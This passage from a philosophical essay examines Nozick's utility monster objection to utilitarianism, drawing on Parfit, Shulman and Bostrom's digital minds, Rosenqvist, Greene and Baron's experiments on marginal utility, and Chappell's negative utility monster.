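We cannot conclude that the monster is impossible just because we cannot imagine its life. In Parfit's own comparison, an oyster cannot imagine a human life, but human lives are possible. Parfit calls the monster impossible because he thinks the laws of nature exclude it. Stroppa replies that it is not at all clear why they should prevent anyone from having an arbitrarily large amount of well-being. Even if the laws do prevent this, a merely possible case can still count against total utilitarianism.

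Our failure to imagine the monster's well-being does more to weaken Nozick's last premise, that the sacrifice would be wrong. We can picture the starving billions but not what the monster gains from their sacrifice, so our horror may reflect only one side of the comparison. Parfit suggests that if we really could imagine such a god-like being, we might begin to doubt our right to equality with it, just as we do not believe lower animals have a right to equality with us.

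In 1984 Parfit thought this reply had some force, but allowed that even a deeply impossible case "may provide a partial test" of a moral principle. He took a firmer view in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (1986), holding that we cannot test a principle on a case we cannot imagine, and that Nozick's monster is therefore not a good objection.

### Parfit's second monster

Parfit replaces Nozick's monster with a different one, an enormous population called Z whose members have lives barely worth living. They never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes". If there are enough of them, Z contains more well-being than a world of ten billion people with excellent lives. In Kitcher's example, ten billion people with 100 units of well-being each have a trillion units in total, while a hundred billion billion people with 0.00001 units each have a thousand trillion. Total utilitarians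 must say that the second world is better, which Parfit calls the Repugnant Conclusion.

He argues that we can imagine this monster, because we know roughly what a drab life would be like and only have to suppose that there are very many such lives. We could not produce Z, because there are not enough resources, but that makes it only technically impossible. He draws a comparison with someone who thinks that only the relief of suffering matters, and whose theory therefore implies that it would be best to destroy all life painlessly. If that person agrees that this would be a terrible outcome, they cannot defend the theory by saying that we are unable to bring it about.

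Parfit later found Z harder to describe. In 2016 he noted that people like us, with only muzak and potatoes, might make their lives fairly good by composing long poems or thinking about intellectual problems, or might find such lives worse than nothing. He therefore supposed that Z's inhabitants were psychologically much simpler than we are.

A ceiling on individual well-being would not stop this monster, because nobody in Z is near it. A limit on how much extra people count would not stop Nozick's monster. A comment quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an online essay, gives the example of a stranger who asks for five dollars and promises something good in return. Under such a limit, you could refuse if the stranger offered to create any number of happy copies of Alice, but not if the stranger offered to create one copy and give her enough well-being.

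Some philosophers reply to Parfit that we cannot imagine such large populations either. He answers that we don't need to, because we can understand the claim that no number of drab lives would outweigh the excellent ones. Stroppa observes that Nozick's defenders can give the same answer: although we may not grasp how good the monster's life is, we can understand the claim that no amount of goodness in one life would outweigh everyone else's.

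The two cases still differ, since we know what we are multiplying when we imagine Z. But this is also true of Nozick's monster if its life is extremely long instead of extremely intense. We know what a good year is like, and we only have to suppose very many of them. The difficulty is then whether the later years keep adding value, which is the question Chappell's coin toss raised, and no longer what we can imagine.

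### Faster and larger minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe nine ways conscious computer minds, if we could build them, might get far more well-being out of resources than we do. Parfit had moved from the quality of lives to the number of lives because the number can plainly grow without limit. Shulman and Bostrom reply that population size is only one of several quantities that could become very large.

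Speed is the clearest example. Computer components switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than a human. At a million times our speed, it would live through 100 million years of experience in one century. If each of those years were worth 1 unit, as in a century-long human life worth 100 units, the total would be a million times the value of the best human life. Parfit said we could not imagine such a life. Its value would still fall short of 400 billion units. Reaching that total would take 400,000 calendar years at the same speed, or one century in which each year of experience was 4,000 times as good. If Chappell is right about core projects, the digital mind would fall much further short.

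The years might indeed be better. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution probably made our worst pains more intense than our greatest pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal or mating gains it as much. Designers of digital minds would not have to preserve this imbalance, and might produce pleasures that no human brain could have. Shulman and Bostrom also speculate that, even if pleasure reaches its maximum when it takes up a mind's whole attention, a larger mind might be more conscious and so contain more of that maximal pleasure. This depends on whether consciousness comes in amounts that we can add up.

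Several of Shulman and Bostrom's other routes do not require any one mind to be especially well off. Digital minds might be easy to copy and need little energy, so the energy that sustains one human being for a month could sustain ten of them for a year. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one being outweighing us with many beings doing so. The objection matters for anyone who relies on a ceiling on well-being. A range of 10,000 units would prevent a single digital mind from outweighing 200 of us at 50 units each, but it would not prevent 40 million and one digital minds from outweighing all of us.

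## Should utilitarians accept the sacrifice?

Utilitarians who cannot rule the monster out can still accept the sacrifice. The American author Sam Harris does this in a note to *The Moral Landscape* (2010), a popular book that bases ethics on the well-being of conscious creatures. According to van der Merwe (2025), in *15 Years On*, Harris says it would be right to sacrifice ourselves to the monster. He adds that such otherworldly cases are largely irrelevant to actual moral problems, and that Nozick ignored the bad psychological effects the arrangement would have on society.

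Psychological effects can change whether a particular sacrifice increases total well-being. In the case of ten people and a monster, if each person loses another 2 units to dread of what comes next, the ten lose 70 in total while the monster gains only 60. But dread is one of the victims' losses, so a critic can outweigh it by raising the monster's gain to 80.

If Harris means that the case is irrelevant to whether utilitarianism is true, he needs an argument for that, and one is not easy to find.

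### Can utilitarians set unreal cases aside?

Rosenqvist (2020) defends utilitarianism in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, but he doubts that utilitarians can dismiss the monster as unreal. Philosophers usually hold that a true moral theory is true in every possible world. A utilitarian might restrict the theory to worlds with our laws of nature, as Parfit's talk of deep impossibility may suggest. Rosenqvist replies by imagining a world like ours except that a tiny miracle gives every bird a little extra lift when it flaps its wings. He thinks it would be odd if a moral theory that is true in our world were false in that one.

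The restriction would not help much anyway, because some similar cases break no laws of nature. One is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which many people find nearly as hard to accept.

Restricting the theory to familiar situations is no better. The monster is unfamiliar, but it raises the familiar problem of how to weigh one person's well-being against another's. Excluding every unusual case would also exclude some that support utilitarianism, such as the case of a doctor who has to choose between saving one patient and saving five.

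Richard Hare and Robert Goodin suggested, more modestly, that our moral intuitions developed to deal with ordinary life and so may not be reliable elsewhere. Rosenqvist has some sympathy with this, but he wants to know why our intuitions would fail in unusual cases. He argues that it can't be lack of practice, since philosophers discuss such cases all the time and mostly have the same intuitions as before. Utilitarians also can't distrust moral intuitions in general, because they rely on several, including the intuitions that pleasure is good and that the doctor should save the five. They need a reason to distrust our reaction to the monster in particular.

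### Judging a different monster

Rosenqvist suggests that we often judge the wrong case without noticing. He borrows a story from the philosopher Brian Weatherson in which Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway, holding up traffic. A driver called Craig shoots them both, and the narrator remarks that Craig did the right thing. Readers easily imagine the shooting, but they fail to imagine that it was right. Instead, they imagine a different story, in which Craig is a murderer.

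Something similar can happen with stipulations about pleasure and pain. Suppose a doctor kills one patient to give her organs to five others, but all six die, the public stops trusting hospitals, and many more people die as a result. We are then told that the killing produced the most pleasure minus pain of any available act. Rosenqvist admits that when he first reads this, he imagines a killing that didn't. He thinks we fill in an imagined scene with whatever would normally go with it, and that these additions can keep us from imagining what we were told to suppose.

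When readers imagine the utility monster, they fill in what they know of other creatures, so they picture a being whose returns diminish steeply and whose pleasure has a maximum. They correctly judge that this being should not get everything. A utilitarian would agree, so the judgement is no evidence against utilitarianism.

The mistake arises because what we must suppose about the monster's pleasure conflicts with everything else we assume about living things. Strangeness alone does not cause it. Rosenqvist cites a bizarre thought experiment that contains no such conflict, in which people have two hundred arms and legs but can control only 1 per cent of their bodies at a time, and would have more control over their lives if surgeons removed the rest. We could remove the conflict from the monster case by adding a bomb that will kill millions unless the monster is fed, but then nobody would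 object to feeding it.

Rosenqvist therefore replaces the monster with an ordinary human being, and intense pleasure with longer-lasting pleasure. Tim can use his resources to give 1,000 people ten seconds of strong pleasure each, or to give one person 11,000 seconds (just over three hours) of equally strong pleasure. The 1,000 people would get only 10,000 seconds in total, so a utilitarian favours giving the pleasure to the one person. Rosenqvist has a weak intuition that this is right. He accepts that others will want to spread the pleasure among more people, but expects them to feel less strongly about this case than about the original monster.

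Perhaps they will, but the new case is also much milder, because nobody gives anything up and ten seconds of pleasure matters little. Suppose instead that Tim could give 1,000 people ten more years of good life each, or give one person 11,000 more years. The proportions are the same and we still know what we are multiplying, yet it is much harder to favour the one person. Someone who changes their answer between the two cases may still have imagined both correctly. They may think that 11,000 years are worth less than 1,100 times as much as ten, which a utilitarian can accept. Or they may think that nobody should lose the chance of ten years so that another person can have thousands, which is an objection to utilitarianism.

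Readers may also insist that they imagined Nozick's monster correctly. Rosenqvist answers that we cannot always tell whether we have, and that if our reaction changes when someone fills in the details, we were probably imagining the wrong case. But he concedes that the new details may be morally relevant, and in the monster's case they clearly are.

He also doubts that trying harder to picture the case will help much. He argues that our moral intuitions become more trustworthy when we vividly imagine the pleasures and pains at stake, much as our eyesight does when we walk closer to an object. But nobody can vividly imagine pleasure as intense as the monster's, or the pleasures of a thousand people at once. He suggests that utility monsters may make poor objections because the case depends on an intensity of pleasure that is highly unnatural to assume.

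### Treating well-being like money

In *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, the psychologists Greene and Baron (2001) report evidence of a related mistake. They ran two studies in which people judged distributions of money or life expectancy. In the money version, people rated imaginary countries where they would have an equal chance of being in the bottom, middle or top third of incomes. As one would expect, they cared more about a rise from $15,000 to $25,000 than one from $40,000 to $50,000.

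They then rated the incomes on a scale from 0 to 100, taking care that each point stood for the same improvement. These ratings already allow for diminishing returns, so a rise from 0 to 25 should be as desirable as a rise from 75 to 100. Finally, they judged countries again, this time described by the ratings instead of by incomes. They still preferred improvements at the bottom of the scale, about as strongly as when the figures were in dollars.

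Greene and Baron conclude that people wrongly apply a sensible rule about goods to utility, "as if utility had utility that declined marginally". They suggest this may explain one classic objection to utilitarian distributions.

Suppose a reader makes this mistake in the small case, unwittingly taking the square root of each being's well-being before adding.

| Policy | Sum of well-being | Sum of square roots |
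|---|---|---|
| No sacrifice | 220 | 49.2 |
| One sacrifice | 230 | 47.7 |
| Four sacrifices | 260 | 16.1 |

The sacrifices raise the total, but to this reader they seem to make things worse, and the last three seem disastrous.

The experiments do not show that everyone who objects to the monster is making this mistake. People asked to give each point on a scale the same value may not succeed. Some may understand perfectly what the points mean and still prefer a safe 50 to an even chance of 0 or 100, because they are cautious about how well their lives go. When the distribution is among different people, many favour equality for its own sake. Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, report that people often prefer a fairer distribution of well-being to a larger total. They hold that psychology can cast doubt on some intuitive arguments against utilitarianism but cannot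 show that utilitarianism is correct.

The findings also cast doubt on Chappell's argument about the coin toss for a hundred good years. In one experiment, Greene and Baron found that people are risk averse about utility as well as money. Such people would refuse the coin toss even if a hundred years were worth exactly twice as much to them as fifty.

Chappell can reply that the choice he describes would be irrational, not merely unpopular. If we measure well-being by the gambles a person *ought* to accept, and one ought to refuse this one, then the second fifty years are worth less by definition. But we rely on intuition to judge that one ought to refuse, and it may be the same intuition that misled the subjects. So utilitarians can't fully rely on both arguments. If caution about utility is a mistake, the coin toss is weak evidence for diminishing value and even weaker evidence for a ceiling.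 If that caution is reasonable, the experiments do less to explain away the objection to the monster. Chappell's point about core projects is safer, since it does not depend on anyone's attitude to gambles.

### A monster in agony

Chappell also tests our reaction by changing the monster until the reaction reverses, as with his negative utility monster, the immortal being in constant agony. A resource that would give a human a week's relief from mild suffering would give this monster a year's relief from torture.

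If the resources do not yet belong to anyone, utilitarians must give the monster all of them. Chappell finds this "very plausibly correct". Rosenqvist reacts similarly to an alien that suffers more than any existing creature could. He thinks it should get far more help than an ordinary suffering human. If they are right, it is not absurd in itself for one individual's interests to outweigh everyone else's combined.

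Giving a heap of supplies to a being in torment does not commit us to feeding Nozick's monster, which is already happy. Relieving agony seems more urgent than adding to bliss, and someone who thinks so can consistently help the first and refuse the second. A total utilitarian who treats a unit of relief and a unit of bliss as equal would disagree that relief is more urgent.

We also have some reason to be wary of our sympathy. Caviola and Greene note that our emotions barely respond to numbers, so saving 1,000 lives feels about the same as saving ten. They also note that a single identifiable victim sometimes moves us more than a hundred statistical ones. The negative monster is an identifiable victim, while the people who would go without are a crowd. The same weakness affects both sides of the original case, since we can't feel the size of the monster's gain or the difference between a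 thousand victims and eight billion.

### Is the objection only about priority?

Chappell tries to explain why Nozick's example seemed so damning if one being's interests may outweigh everyone else's. On the first explanation, which is close to Rosenqvist's, the monster we picture has a modest upper limit on its well-being, so feeding everyone to it would lower the total, and we are right to be appalled.

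His second explanation is that readers who say they can imagine a real utility monster and still object may be responding to how well off each monster is to begin with. According to prioritarianism, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The negative monster is the worst-off being, so helping it has great priority, whereas Nozick's monster is usually supposed to be doing well already. If so, the example adds nothing to the familiar disagreement between utilitarians and prioritarians. Some utilitarians regard prioritarianism as a minor variant of their own view. Others treat the preference for helping the worse off as a useful rule of thumb, because resources usually do the most good there.

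The square roots in the table can also represent this view. A prioritarian might deliberately add up square roots, and would then reject every sacrifice in the small case. But this kind of priority only raises the threshold for accepting a sacrifice. Taking all 20 units from each of the ten people becomes an improvement once the monster's well-being exceeds 2,420, compared with 220 for a total utilitarian. With eight billion victims, the thresholds are about 1.3 billion trillion units and 160 billion. To exclude the monster altogether, prioritarians would have to say that there is a limit to how much extra well-being can matter, however much of it one being has. The prioritarian explanation therefore suits readers who think that the monster's gains should count for less, but not those who think that no gain could ever be large enough.

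The negative monster also raises a difficulty for prioritarians, which Chappell credits to Theron Pummer. If the being is far enough below everyone else, the slightest relief to it may justify imposing great harm on all of us. For example, if a unit of well-being counts 1,000 times as much when it goes to this being as when it goes to us, sparing it one unit of suffering would justify taking 999 units of well-being from ordinary people. Total utilitarians would reject that trade.

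Another possibility is that people want benefits to reach as many individuals as possible. In a case an anonymous referee put to Chappell, the monster is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. We have ten resources, each of which relieves two units of the monster's suffering or one unit of anyone else's. If everyone gets one, the monster rises to −218 and the others to −199. If the monster gets all ten, everyone ends up at −200.

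Giving everything to the monster removes 20 units of suffering instead of 11, helps the worst off and leaves everyone equal. Anyone who would still rather share the resources cannot be motivated by total well-being, priority for the worst off or equality of outcome, so they must think each person has a claim to some help. Chappell thinks it is unfair to treat people identically when their needs differ, though he allows that he may be wrong. He expects the opposite intuition to be tentative at best. That seems right for this case, but the nine lose very little in it, only one unit of relief each.

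### When the others must die

So far the negative monster has taken nothing from anyone. Chappell next supposes that the resources already belong to people, who may die without them. He stipulates that there will be no future generations, to leave aside what we might do for them. Humanity can either enjoy its last few years or end early so that the monster suffers less.

He grants that the utilitarian verdict is now much less obvious, but he finds it defensible and doesn't think it should embarrass anyone. He writes that losing his own life would be a great loss to him, but a much smaller one than centuries of torture. He suspects that critics are biased towards the status quo, and asks why the monster should have to suffer just because we start out with the resources it needs.

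A defender of rights will deny that this is bias. If people can acquire things justly, their ownership is a reason not to take those things, even when someone else needs them more. A utilitarian can reply that many people hold resources through luck and did nothing to earn them. This reply is weaker against Nozick's version, in which the monster consumes the people themselves, because it is much less natural to describe someone's body as a resource they happen to possess.

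How much the negative monster can prove depends on what the sacrifice involves. Someone may readily give up a share of unowned resources, agree more reluctantly to be taxed for the monster's relief, and still deny that anyone may kill them for it. Sympathy for a being in torment makes the sacrifice easier to understand, and perhaps admirable in those who volunteer. But the monster's greater suffering does not answer Nozick's objection that we have separate lives and may not be used for one another's benefit.
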